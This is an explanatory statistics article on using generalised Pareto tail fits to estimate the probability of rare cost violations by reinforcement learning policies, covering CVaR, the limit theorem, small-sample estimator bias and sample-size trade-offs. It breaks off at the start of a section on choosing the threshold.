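# The fragility of extreme-value tail fitting for estimating rare cost violations in learning systems

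## Episode costs, tail risk and the generalised Pareto model

Extreme-value tail fitting is a statistical method for estimating the probability of events rarer than any in the available data. An analyst fits a standard curve to the highest observed values and uses it to estimate the probability of even higher ones. Hydrologists and insurers have used the method for decades. More recently, researchers have applied it to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that trains a system by trial and error to collect reward. They use it to estimate the probability of rare events in which a trained system does something costly or dangerous. Their data are often scarce, a few observations can change the fitted curve, and a decision about whether a system is safe may depend on the result.

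### A budget on the average

A reinforcement learning system chooses its actions using a rule called a policy. Running the policy for one complete episode produces a rollout. Besides the reward, the designer assigns each step a safety cost of zero or more for undesirable behaviour. The episode cost, C, is the sum of these costs over one rollout. In Safety-Gymnasium, a common set of simulated test tasks, a robot navigating among hazards incurs a cost at every step on which it breaks a safety rule, and a simulated runner incurs a cost of one at every step on which it exceeds a speed limit.

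The designer also sets a budget, d, the highest episode cost allowed. A rollout with C > d is a violation. The starting state, the environment and often the policy itself involve chance, so C varies between rollouts and each policy has a distribution of episode costs. The tail is the part of that distribution with the highest and rarest costs.

Most methods for training under a safety limit look only at the mean of the distribution. They search for the policy with the highest expected reward, subject to

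J_C = E[C] ≤ d.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) object in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can satisfy this constraint on average and still exceed the cost limit in many episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety by the same constraint but notes that it does not guarantee a cost of at most d on every trajectory. Experimenters also cannot observe the expected cost directly, so they estimate it by averaging over as many rollouts as they can run.

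Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example in which a policy's mean cost is within budget even though some rollouts far exceed it. The budget is 25, and out of 100 rollouts the policy incurs no cost in 90 and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is therefore 10, well within budget, but one rollout in ten incurs four times the budgeted cost.

Training on the mean does not correct this. Many algorithms enforce the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight on cost that grows while the estimated mean exceeds d and shrinks while it is below d. The update depends only on J_C − d, so two policies with a mean cost of 10 get the same correction, even if one costs exactly 10 every time and the other is the policy in the example.

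### Quantiles and conditional value at risk

Two standard quantities describe the tail more directly. Write F(x) = P(C ≤ x) for the distribution function of episode cost. The quantile at level p is the smallest cost that at least a fraction p of rollouts does not exceed:

q_p = inf{x : F(x) ≥ p}.

In finance this quantity is called value at risk. It marks where the tail begins but does not measure how large the costs are beyond that point. In the example, 90% of the rollouts have zero cost, so the 90% quantile is zero and the policy would satisfy a limit on that quantile, just as it satisfies the limit on the mean.

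Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, fills the gap. It is the average cost of the worst stated fraction α of rollouts, and its formula averages all the quantiles above level 1 − α:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ q_p dp, with p running from 1 − α to 1.

For the example policy, the CVaR of the worst 10% is 100. The literature often replaces the integral with a shorthand, the mean of C given that C is at or above the quantile. The two agree for continuous costs, the case to which Troop, Godin and Yu (2021) restrict themselves in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, but they can differ greatly when costs have ties. In the example, the 90% quantile is zero and every rollout costs at least zero, so the shorthand averages over all 100 rollouts and returns 10. The meaning of α also varies between papers. Troop and colleagues use it for the confidence level, so their α = 0.9 corresponds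 to α = 0.1 in Tetteh and Fleming. Naming the fraction in words, as in "the worst 10%", avoids the confusion.

How far can the tail run ahead of a mean that complies? Since costs are never negative, the worst fraction α alone contributes α × CVaR_α to the mean, and the mean can be no smaller than that contribution. A policy that keeps its mean within d therefore has

CVaR_α ≤ d/α.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves a version of this bound with an extra term for errors in a learned cost distribution. Without that term, the bound permits a cost of ten times the budget d in the worst 10% of rollouts. A policy can reach this limit. For example, if d = 25, a policy that costs 250 in one rollout out of ten and nothing in the rest has a mean cost of exactly 25.

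### Tails measured in navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming measured this gap for five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, PointGoal1, PointGoal2 and PointButton1. SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian add a Lagrange multiplier to a general-purpose learning method, while CPO and FOCOPS build the limit on expected cost into each policy update. The researchers took the final policy from each training run, ran it for 100 fresh episodes with a new layout each time, and averaged the ten highest episode costs to estimate the CVaR of the worst 10%. They call a policy tail-safe if that average is within the budget, which was 25 throughout.

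| Task | Algorithm | CVaR of the worst 10% | Multiple of budget | Mean cost | Return (total reward) | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 110 | 4.4 | 47 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 116 | 4.6 | 48 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 134 | 5.4 | 52 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 139 | 5.6 | 19 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 229 | 9.2 | 55 | 10.2 | 4 |
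| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 246 | 9.8 | 86 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 350 | 14.0 | 87 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 353 | 14.1 | 79 | 5.2 | 2 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 455 | 18.2 | 51 | 0.0 | 1 |

The tail cost ranges from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, and no row is tail-safe. But eight of the nine rows fail the ordinary test on the mean as well, so an evaluator would not need CVaR to reject them. (That is also how some of them exceed the tenfold bound, which applies only to policies whose mean complies.)

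In the CPO row for PointGoal1, the mean cost of 19 is within budget, but the worst 10% of episodes average 139. Those episodes contribute 13.9 to the mean, nearly three quarters of all the cost, while the other 90% average less than 6. CPO's compliant mean also comes with a low return of 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms.

One row from three training runs would be thin evidence by itself, but the same paper reports two more cases, both on a task called PointPush1. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a tail of 76, and the paper's own algorithm, OQ-SAC, had a mean of 20 and a tail of 204. On the locomotion tasks, a low mean can come with a harmless tail. For example, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 2.9 and a worst-10% average of 6.1 on Ant, a simulated walking robot. The gap between mean and tail therefore appears only in some settings, and finding out which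 ones requires measuring the tail. The measurements are also coarse, since each uses ten episodes per run. Only PointGoal1 has results for all five algorithms.

In an evaluation of 100 episodes, the worst 10% contains ten episodes, which is enough for a rough estimate of their average cost. The worst 1% is a single episode, and for the worst 0.1% there is nothing to average. A model of the tail can help estimate the average cost in these rarer cases.

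### The limit theorem

Peaks over threshold is the usual procedure. Choose a high cost u, the threshold. Call each observed cost above it an exceedance, and study only the amounts by which the exceedances pass u. Those amounts have their own distribution, the excess distribution:

F_u(y) = P(C − u ≤ y | C > u) = [F(u + y) − F(u)] / [1 − F(u)].

De Haan (1971), in *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times*, introduces the same object as the remaining lifetime of a light bulb that has already burned for t hours. He found that if this remaining lifetime, suitably rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution as t grows, the limit must belong to either the exponential or the Pareto family.

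His reasoning explains why such a general result can hold. Suppose the excesses over a very high threshold follow some limiting distribution G. Now raise the threshold further, by y. What remains is still a set of excesses over a very high threshold, so it must follow the same G after a change of units, by a factor A(y), say. The probability of getting past y and then past a further x in the new units is the product of two separate probabilities:

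1 − G(y + xA(y)) = (1 − G(x))(1 − G(y)).

De Haan showed that A(y) must then equal 1 + cy for some constant c. The solution is the exponential distribution when c = 0 and a Pareto distribution when c > 0. He considered only quantities with no upper limit, which rules out a negative c.

Balkema and de Haan took the work further in *Residual Life Time at Great Age* (1974), and Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, turned the idea into a method for estimating the probability of future extremely large observations. The result now carries all three names. In words, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem is that for a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, or GPD. In symbols, as Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005), in *The Peaks–over–Thresholds (POT) Method*, state it, there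 is a positive function σ(u) such that

sup |F_u(y) − G_{ξ,σ(u)}(y)| → 0 as u → x_F,

where the supremum runs over all possible excesses y, x_F is the upper endpoint of the distribution (the highest possible cost, or infinity if there is none), and G is the GPD:

G_{ξ,σ}(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ) if ξ ≠ 0,

G_{0,σ}(y) = 1 − exp(−y/σ) if ξ = 0.

The scale σ > 0 sets the width of the tail and the shape ξ sets how fast it thins out. De Haan's constant c is ξ in units where σ = 1.

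The convergence holds if and only if F lies in a maximum domain of attraction, meaning that the maximum of n independent draws from F, under some rescaling, converges to a non-trivial distribution as n grows. The ξ of that limiting distribution is also the ξ of the GPD. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, credit Pickands with the full equivalence, and Balkema and de Haan with the cases where ξ is zero or positive. Pickands notes that all common continuous distributions meet the condition, but episode costs that count violations in whole numbers are not continuous, so this result does not automatically extend to them.

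The definition of the domain of attraction assumes independence, and analysts assume it again when they treat a batch of observed costs as independent draws from one distribution F. The theorem applies in the limit as the threshold u rises indefinitely, or towards the upper endpoint if costs have a ceiling, and it gives no guarantee about the size of the error at any fixed u. Belzile and Davison (2026) note in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* that analysts fit asymptotic models to data that are not asymptotic, so the trustworthiness of any extrapolation depends on how well the model fits.

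### What the shape means

When ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than −σ/ξ, so the model puts a ceiling of u − σ/ξ on the episode cost. The uniform distribution, for example, has ξ = −1. An episode of 1,000 steps with a cost of at most one per step has a true ceiling of 1,000, but the fitted ceiling may fall anywhere above the highest cost in the sample.

When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential. Raising the cost level by σ multiplies the probability of exceeding it by about 0.37, however high the level already is. The tails of the normal, lognormal and gamma distributions all approach this form as the threshold rises.

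When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and the probability of exceeding x falls only as a power of x, roughly x^(−1/ξ), as it does for the Pareto and Cauchy distributions and for Student's t. Heavy tails also make averages unreliable, because moments of order 1/ξ and above do not exist. The variance is infinite once ξ reaches 0.5, and the mean is infinite once ξ reaches 1. Troop and colleagues point out that the CVaR is then infinite as well.

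The shape that best describes the data can differ from the limiting shape. Excesses of a normal distribution have a limiting ξ of zero, but they approach it so slowly that, Belzile and Davison report, a GPD fitted to normal data has a negative shape at any practical threshold. They do not regard this as fatal, because they judge the fitted curve by whether it extrapolates usefully to the levels that matter, which depends on the application.

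### Extrapolating beyond the observed costs

The obvious estimate of the probability of a violation is the counting estimate, the fraction of observed rollouts that are violations. It needs no tail model and works well when violations are frequent. But if the true probability is 1 in 1,000 and the test has only 200 rollouts, no outcome gives an estimate near the truth. About 82% of the time, the sample contains no violations and the estimate is zero. Otherwise, the estimate is at least 1 in 200, which is five times the true probability. Averaging the worst costs to estimate a CVaR also relies on scarce observations, and Troop and colleagues give the resulting volatility as their reason for using a tail model.

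Peaks over threshold gets around this by borrowing information from costs that are high without being violations. For any cost x above the threshold,

P(C > x) = P(C > u) × P(C − u > x − u | C > u).

The threshold is low enough for plenty of rollouts to pass it, so counting will do for the first factor: with k exceedances among n rollouts, it is about k/n. The GPD supplies the second. Together they give

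P(C > x) ≈ (k/n)(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or (k/n)exp(−(x − u)/σ) when ξ = 0. Embrechts and colleagues attribute this estimator to the statistician Richard Smith, who proposed it in 1987. Setting x = d gives the probability of a violation, even if no violation has ever occurred. Solving the formula for x instead gives the quantile at a level p above the threshold,

q_p ≈ u + (σ/ξ)[((n/k)(1 − p))^(−ξ) − 1],

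and, provided ξ < 1, the average cost of the worst fraction 1 − p is (q_p + σ − ξu)/(1 − ξ).

Extrapolating with a GPD has a better foundation than extending a smooth curve through the observed points. If the excesses over u follow a GPD exactly, then so do the excesses over any higher threshold v, with the same shape and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). Excesses in the unobserved part of the tail therefore have the same distribution as those in the observed part, up to a change of scale. This property makes the GPD attractive for reinforcement learning. In *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, NS, Wang and colleagues (2023) cite the ability to extrapolate to unseen values as an advantage of the GPD when failures are too rare to sample, and Gao and colleagues fit one to cumulative cost during training.

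Embrechts and colleagues apply the method in favourable conditions, to 2,167 Danish fire losses of more than one million kroner each, from 1980 to 1990. A threshold of 10 million leaves 109 exceedances, and the fit gives ξ ≈ 0.50 and σ ≈ 6.98. The fitted model gives a probability of about 1 in 9,700 that such a loss exceeds 300 million. No recorded loss was that large, so counting would have given an estimate of zero. The estimated 99% quantile is 27.3 million, with a 95% confidence interval from 23.3 to 33.1 million. The estimated average of the worst 1% is 58.2 million, but its interval runs from 41.6 to 154.7 million, so even with 109 exceedances the upper limit is well over twice the estimate.

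A safety evaluation will often have fewer. Take an invented policy with a budget of 25 and 200 rollouts, none of them a violation. The threshold is 10, there are 20 exceedances, and the scale is 3. The probability of a violation now depends on the shape alone:

| Shape ξ | Highest cost the model allows | Estimated P(C > 25) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 25 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 40 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0 | no limit | about 1 in 1,500 |
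| 0.2 | no limit | 1 in 320 |
| 0.4 | no limit | about 1 in 160 |

The absence of violations in the sample is little evidence for one row over another, since even under the last row, 200 rollouts would contain no violation more than a quarter of the time. Choosing between the rows therefore depends on how precisely ξ can be estimated from the 20 exceedances.

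## Estimating the tail from a few dozen exceedances

After the analyst sets a threshold, the data are k excesses, y₁ to y_k, from which the analyst must estimate the shape ξ and the scale σ. Analysts mostly use maximum likelihood, moments, probability-weighted moments or the Hill estimator. *Efficient likelihood-based inference for the generalized Pareto distribution* (Nagatsuka and Balakrishnan, 2021) notes that most existing methods work satisfactorily only over a limited range of parameters. Choosing a method is harder with a small sample. Belzile and Davison's review of threshold selection suggests using at least about 20 exceedances, and 200 rollouts with a threshold at the 90th percentile give exactly 20.

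### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood picks the pair (ξ, σ) that makes the observed excesses most probable. The GPD has density (1/σ)(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ − 1). Evaluating it at each excess, multiplying the results and taking the logarithm gives the function to maximise:

ℓ(ξ, σ) = −k log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ).

No closed formula gives the estimates of the shape ξ and scale σ, so a computer has to search for them. Rewriting the problem in terms of the ratio ξ/σ reduces the search to one dimension, which makes it easier. The method works for both positive and negative ξ.

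However, the search can go wrong if it allows ξ below −1, because the density then rises towards the ceiling at −σ/ξ and becomes infinite there. Lowering the ceiling towards the highest observed excess therefore sends the likelihood to infinity, whatever the rest of the data. Software avoids this useless solution by looking for a local maximum among less extreme shapes. But McRobie (2018), in *Elemental unbiased estimators for the Generalized Pareto tail*, notes that the likelihood sometimes has no local maximum, and that small samples and negative shapes cause problems for the search. *An Asymptotic Framework for Closed-Form Estimators from Surrogate Estimating Equations* (2026) points out that when the threshold is a third unknown, the likelihood can be unbounded unless the analyst also caps the shape from above.

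How often the search fails depends partly on the algorithm. Ashkar and Tatsambon (2007), in *Some Parameter Estimators in the Generalized Pareto Model*, cite a 1987 simulation by Hosking and Wallis with a true shape of −0.4. The search failed to converge in over 41% of samples of size 15 and over 14% of samples of size 25. Ashkar and Tatsambon repeated the simulation with a newer algorithm, which never failed. However, an algorithm that always converges can still give a poor estimate, and the size of the error matters more than the convergence rate.

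### A fit to 20 exceedances

For large k, and provided ξ is above −1/2, the maximum likelihood estimates are approximately normal around the true values. Ruckdeschel and Horbenko (2010), in *Optimally-Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models*, work out the information matrix, and its inverse gives

Var(ξ̂) ≈ (1 + ξ)²/k,

Var(σ̂) ≈ 2σ²(1 + ξ)/k,

Cov(ξ̂, σ̂) ≈ −σ(1 + ξ)/k.

(Some papers write the shape with the opposite sign. In *Calibration of the Pareto and related distributions* (2019), for example, the same covariance is positive.)

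The correlation between the shape and scale estimates is −1/√(2(1 + ξ)), or about −0.67 when ξ = 0.1. It is negative because a larger ξ with a smaller σ gives nearly the same curve over the range where most of the excesses lie. The product σ(1 + ξ) is asymptotically independent of the shape estimate, and *Statistics of extreme ocean environments* (2018) uses it in place of σ to make computation easier. Sampling error therefore mostly shifts ξ and σ in opposite directions while σ(1 + ξ) stays constant. The resulting curves are similar near the threshold but diverge far above it.

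Take an invented evaluation with n = 200 rollouts, a threshold of u = 20 and k = 20 exceedances, for which maximum likelihood gives a shape of 0.1 and a scale of 5. The standard errors are

1.1/√20 ≈ 0.25 for the shape,

5 × √(2.2/20) ≈ 1.7 for the scale.

The usual 95% interval for the shape ξ, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from −0.38 to 0.58. At the lower end the tail stops at a finite cost, and at the upper end it is so heavy that the variance is infinite. The table gives the estimated probability of an episode cost above 50 as the shape varies along the line σ(1 + ξ) = 5.5.

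| Shape ξ | Scale σ | Highest cost the model allows | Estimated P(C > 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.38 | 8.9 | 43 | 0 |
| −0.15 | 6.5 | 63 | about 1 in 28,000 |
| 0.10 (the estimate) | 5.0 | no limit | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.35 | 4.1 | no limit | about 1 in 380 |
| 0.58 | 3.5 | no limit | about 1 in 220 |

Moving the shape parameter from one standard error below its estimate to one above changes the estimated probability by a factor of more than 70. The estimate also depends on the fraction of rollouts above the threshold, but that is 0.1 with a standard error of only about 0.02, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the fitted curve. This uncertainty shrinks slowly with more data. Excluding zero from the interval around the shape estimate of 0.1 would take about 465 exceedances, or 4,650 rollouts at the same rate.

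### Bias and skewness in small samples

These standard errors come from a large-sample approximation, but 20 exceedances is a small sample. They also use the estimated shape in place of the true one, so underestimating the shape makes the result look more precise than it is. If the true shape were 0.4, the standard error would be 0.31, but an analyst who estimated 0.1 would report 0.25.

Underestimates are also more common than overestimates. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, simulated samples of 20 to 50 from exact GPDs. The errors in the shape were strongly skewed towards low values, and the typical estimate was too low. The scale estimates were biased upwards, which partly compensated, but extrapolation far into the tail still tended to underestimate extreme events, which is the more dangerous error in a safety evaluation.

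*Bias-Corrected Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Parameters of the Generalized Pareto Distribution* (Giles, Feng and Godwin, 2011) measures the bias using 50,000 simulated samples for each setting. With a true shape of 0.1 and 50 exceedances, the shape estimate averaged about 0.04, which is 57% too low, and the scale estimate was on average 6% too high. The reported mean squared error implies a standard deviation of about 0.18 for the shape estimate, compared with 0.16 from the large-sample formula. The leading term of the bias is inversely proportional to the number of exceedances, so at 20 exceedances it would be roughly −0.14, larger in magnitude than the true shape.

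They also derive a correction that subtracts the estimated bias. In the same setting, it reduced the average error from −57% to +4% and the mean squared error by about a fifth. The correction becomes unbounded as the estimated shape approaches −1/3, so they apply it only when the estimate is at least −0.2. On a real dataset of 36 measurements of flaws in steel, it changed the estimated shape from −0.195 to 0.153, and so changed the fitted tail from bounded to heavy.

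In another of their examples, nearly the same size as the invented evaluation, they fitted a GPD to the 24 days between July 2008 and July 2009 on which the Dow Jones index rose by more than 3%. The estimated shape was 0.39 with a standard error of 0.34, so the usual 95% interval runs from −0.27 to 1.04. That range includes shapes that put a limit on the possible gain and shapes that make the average gain infinite. The bias correction raised the estimated shape to 0.50. It barely changed the 99% quantile, from 6.94% to 6.97%, but raised the average of the highest 1% from 11.2% to 12.8%.

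A profile likelihood interval is better than a symmetric one because it can be longer on one side. It keeps every value of the quantity of interest that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, with the other parameter readjusted for each value. Belzile and Davison applied it to 142 daily rainfall totals above 27 mm at a Venezuelan airport. They estimated the median of the highest daily total in fifty years at 148 mm, with an interval from 109 to 247 mm. A symmetric interval would have badly understated the upper limit. Such an error can be dangerous in this region, where about 911 mm of rain fell in three days in December 1999 and landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people. A standard extreme-value fit to annual maxima up to 1998 gives such an event a return period of about 18 million years, although more sophisticated models produced much more reasonable figures.

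Even likelihood-based methods are slightly inaccurate in small samples. For *Improved inference for the generalized Pareto distribution*, Pires, Cysneiros and Cribari-Neto (2018) simulated samples of 25 with a true shape of 0.5 and tested that value. A likelihood-ratio test with a nominal error rate of 5% rejected it 7.0% of the time, and one of their adjusted versions brought this down to 5.2%. But adjustment barely improved the shape estimate itself, whose root mean squared error was about 0.35 before and 0.33 after.

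All of these simulations drew from an exact GPD. With real data, a threshold that is too low adds a bias that no small-sample correction removes. Ruckdeschel and Horbenko add that maximum likelihood loses its optimality even when the data depart only slightly from the model.

### Moments and probability-weighted moments

The method of moments avoids the search altogether. A GPD has mean σ/(1 − ξ) and variance σ²/((1 − ξ)²(1 − 2ξ)). Setting these equal to the sample mean ȳ and sample variance s² of the excesses gives

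ξ̂ = ½(1 − ȳ²/s²),  σ̂ = ½ȳ(1 + ȳ²/s²).

The formula for ξ̂ always gives a value below 0.5, because a GPD with a shape of 0.5 or more has no finite variance to match. The method's standard errors require an even lighter tail. NAG's *G07BFF*, a fitting routine in a numerical software library, returns large-sample variances for this method only if the estimated shape is below 0.25.

Squaring the excesses gives the highest ones great influence. Probability-weighted moments reduce it by combining the ordinary mean, α₀ = E[Y], with a weighted mean, α₁ = E[Y(1 − F(Y))], in which each excess counts in proportion to the probability that a fresh one would be higher. For a GPD these are σ/(1 − ξ) and σ/(2(2 − ξ)), so

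ξ̂ = 2 − α₀/(α₀ − 2α₁),  σ̂ = 2α₀α₁/(α₀ − 2α₁),

with sample versions of α₀ and α₁. L-moments are linear combinations of the same quantities. Because the sample versions are linear in the data, Belzile and Davison credit these estimators with good small-sample properties. They require a finite mean, so ξ must be below 1, and NAG's routine gives variances only below 1/2. *Improving PWM Methods for the GEV Distribution* relays an objection that Coles and Dixon raised in 1999 about a closely related distribution. The method assumes a finite mean in advance, and a likelihood method could use the same assumption.

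Both moment methods can also assign zero probability to a value already in the sample. This happens when the estimated shape is negative and the fitted ceiling falls below that value. Ashkar and Tatsambon counted how often this occurs and compared the methods' errors, using 1,000 simulated samples for each setting. The table shows their results for 25 exceedances. The errors are root mean squared errors in the excess that only one in 100 exceedances would pass, relative to its true value.

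| True shape ξ | Error, maximum likelihood | Error, moments | Error, probability-weighted moments | Impossible fits, moments | Impossible fits, probability-weighted moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 81% | 56% | 59% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 38% | 46% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0 | 36% | 29% | 34% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| −0.2 | 25% | 22% | 27% | 6.4% | 11.2% |
| −0.4 | 16% | 18% | 23% | 15.1% | 18.8% |

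Maximum likelihood never produced an impossible fit, but it had the largest errors for heavy tails. The method of moments probably did better there partly because its shape estimate cannot exceed 0.5, which rules out the most extreme extrapolations. That limit helps when the true shape is 0.4 but would hurt if it were 0.7. The choice of estimator matters most in extrapolation, since the methods were almost equally accurate at most shapes when estimating the excess that one in ten exceedances would pass, a level inside the range of the data.

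McRobie shows that bias, at least, can be avoided. He builds estimators of the shape from the logarithms of three gaps between ordered observations, and proves that they are exactly unbiased for every ξ and for samples as small as three. But being unbiased does not make them precise. In his comparison, an established estimator that is heavily biased in small samples usually had a slightly smaller mean squared error than a combination of the unbiased ones.

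### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator uses the costs themselves instead of the excesses. Sort the costs from highest to lowest, C₍₁₎ ≥ C₍₂₎ ≥ …, take the (k + 1)th as the threshold, and average the log ratios:

H = (1/k) Σ log(C₍ᵢ₎/C₍ₖ₊₁₎), with i running from 1 to k.

If the tail is exactly Pareto, so that P(C > x) is proportional to x^(−1/ξ), each log ratio behaves like an exponential variable with mean ξ. H then estimates the shape ξ with variance ξ²/k. For ξ = 0.1 and k = 20, the standard error is about 0.02, a tenth of the standard error for maximum likelihood.

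Much of that precision comes from assumptions about the tail. The estimator is valid only for ξ > 0, and because every log ratio is zero or positive, H can never indicate a bounded tail. H also depends on where the cost scale starts. If costs follow the fitted model of the worked example exactly, with ξ = 0.1, σ = 5 and u = 20, the log ratios average 0.22, more than twice the true shape. Adding 100 to every cost leaves the shape unchanged but lowers the average to about 0.04. The average equals ξ only if σ = ξu, as in a pure Pareto tail.

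*Estimation of the shape parameter of a generalized Pareto distribution* (2012) found in simulations that the Hill estimator often had a small mean squared error but a large bias. The estimate also depends strongly on k, with high variance when k is small and bias when it is large. Németh and Zempléni (2018), in *Regression estimator for the tail index*, report that when k is chosen automatically, some distributions need more than 10,000 observations for a reasonably accurate estimate. With one such rule and a true shape of 1, the average estimate was 0.85 from samples of 500 and 0.86 from samples of 10,000, so twenty times as much data barely reduced the bias.

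### How many samples a tail model saves

In *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025) tested whether tail models need fewer samples than counting. They asked how many independent samples are needed to estimate p = P(X > x) to within 10% of its true value with 95% confidence.

The paper's bound for counting is n ≥ (3/δ²) log(2/δ₀)/p, or about 1,107/p, where δ = 0.1 is the permitted relative error and δ₀ = 0.05 is the permitted chance of exceeding that error. The paper's introduction gives 480/p, which matches this formula with base-10 logarithms. The usual normal approximation gives about 384/p. For a one-in-a-million event, counting needs between about 400 million and 1.1 billion samples.

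Knowing the family of the distribution greatly reduces the number of samples needed. The table shows the paper's bounds on sample size at p = 1 in a million. Samples of these sizes are sufficient, but smaller ones were enough in the simulations.

| What the analyst assumes | How the bound grows as p shrinks | Sufficient samples at p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (counting) | 1/p | 1.1 billion |
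| Gaussian, variance known | log(1/p) | 18,000 |
| Gaussian, mean and variance unknown | log²(1/p) | 190,000 |
| Exponential | log²(1/p) | 150,000 |
| Pareto, starting point known | log²(1/p) | 150,000 |
| Pareto, starting point unknown | log²(1/p) | 200,000 |
| GPD with 0 < ξ < 0.5, starting point known | (log(1/p))^((1 + 2ξ)/ξ) | depends on an unspecified constant |

The exponent in the last row is close to 4 for a shape just under 0.5, but it is 12 for a shape of 0.1. In simulations with a GPD of shape 0.5, counting needed fewer samples than the GPD estimator for probabilities of about one in a million or larger, even though the data came from an exact GPD and the model was therefore correct. Ahn and colleagues point out that practitioners often apply extreme value theory to probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Their experiments suggest that counting may be the most reliable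 choice in that range.

They then drew data from a distribution whose density is proportional to (log(1 + x)/(1 + x))³. Its tail has a limiting shape of 0.5, but the logarithm makes the excesses approach a GPD very slowly. For events with a probability of about one in a million, the fitted estimate was more than 10% off after over a billion samples, at every threshold in a comprehensive set. They report this result without showing the data. A billion samples would contain about 1,000 such events, so counting them would give an estimate within 10% almost every time.

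Choosing the wrong distribution family can cause even larger errors. For a dataset with mean 10 and variance 2, a Gaussian fit put the probability of exceeding 16.3 at about 4 in a million, and a GPD fit to the same data put it about 1,000 times higher.

These findings may not extend to tail fitting in general. The GPD estimator in the study takes the shape from an adaptive version of the Hill estimator, which chooses k by checking when the estimates begin to drift. It takes the scale from a median of means, which splits the sample into blocks, averages each block and uses the median of the averages. Ahn and colleagues did not test maximum likelihood. Their analysis also covers only heavy tails, and the simulated shape of 0.5 falls just outside the range of the theorem, which requires a finite variance.

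The large-sample variances given earlier imply that, for the same GPD with a known starting point, maximum likelihood would reach the required accuracy at a probability of one in a million with about 430,000 samples. That is roughly a thousandth of what counting needs, so most of the failure on exact GPD data seems to come from the choice of estimator. The failure on the logarithmic density is more worrying, because a mismatch between the tail and the GPD affects every estimator.

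### A favourable test with a million samples

Bai, Lam and Engelke (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Rare-Event Simulation without Variance Reduction*. They generated a million samples, fitted a GPD by maximum likelihood to the highest 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, and compared the resulting estimate with the fraction of the same samples in which the event occurred. In most examples they repeated this 1,000 times. In the first example, they estimated the probability that the average of ten standard normal variables exceeds 1.5, which is 1.05 in a million.

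| Method | Exceedances | Mean estimate (per million) | Standard deviation (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | none needed | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| GPD, highest 1% | 10,000 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| GPD, highest 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| GPD, highest 0.01% | 100 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Over 30% of the counting estimates were zero. With 1,000 exceedances, the GPD estimate was nearly unbiased, and counting would have needed about 2.8 million samples to match its standard deviation. The advantage was greatest for averages of very heavy-tailed Pareto variables, where counting would have needed 25 million.

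Similar gains appeared for random walks, a queueing system and a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits. For the network, the rare event was random noise in the image changing the predicted digit. With Gaussian noise, the GPD estimates averaged 1.03 in a million, compared with 1.10 in a million from pooling all the simulations, and their standard deviation was slightly more than half that of estimates made by counting. With one heavy-tailed kind of noise, the GPD estimates were about 29% too high on average.

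The two studies use different tests. Bai and colleagues compare how much the estimates vary at a fixed sample size, chosen so that the expected number of events is about one or fewer. Almost any sensible model can improve on counting with so few events, and a standard deviation of 58% of the true value counts as a success. Ahn and colleagues increase the sample size until the error is within 10%. By then there are hundreds of events to count, and any remaining bias in the tail model is decisive. The fit to the highest 1% in the table, for example, was 44% too low on average, and more samples at the same threshold would reduce its variance but not this bias. Bai and colleagues also used maximum likelihood with a threshold set in advance, which avoids the weaknesses of the Hill estimator.

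Their method failed when they extrapolated further. Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2 in the first example lowers the true probability to 1.27 in ten billion. With 1,000 exceedances, the median estimate was about 1/73 of the true probability, but a few enormous estimates pulled the mean above four times the true value. Counting gave an estimate of zero every time. Bai and colleagues conclude that the method works best with a large simulation, a heavy tail and a target close to the threshold.

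A safety evaluation with 200 rollouts meets the first of these conditions poorly. The nearest comparison in the study is its smallest fit, which used 100 exceedances, five times as many as the worked example. For the Pareto averages, that fit had to extrapolate from a probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10 million. In the heaviest-tailed case, the median estimate was less than half the true value, the highest was about 500 times the true value, and the estimates had five times the standard deviation of those from counting. In the three lighter-tailed cases, the fit varied less than counting, but its median was always too low.

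## Where to place the threshold

A low threshold leaves many exceedances, so the fitted shape and scale vary little between samples, but a GPD may describe the excesses badly. Raising the threshold makes the GPD a better approximation but leaves fewer exceedances to fit.

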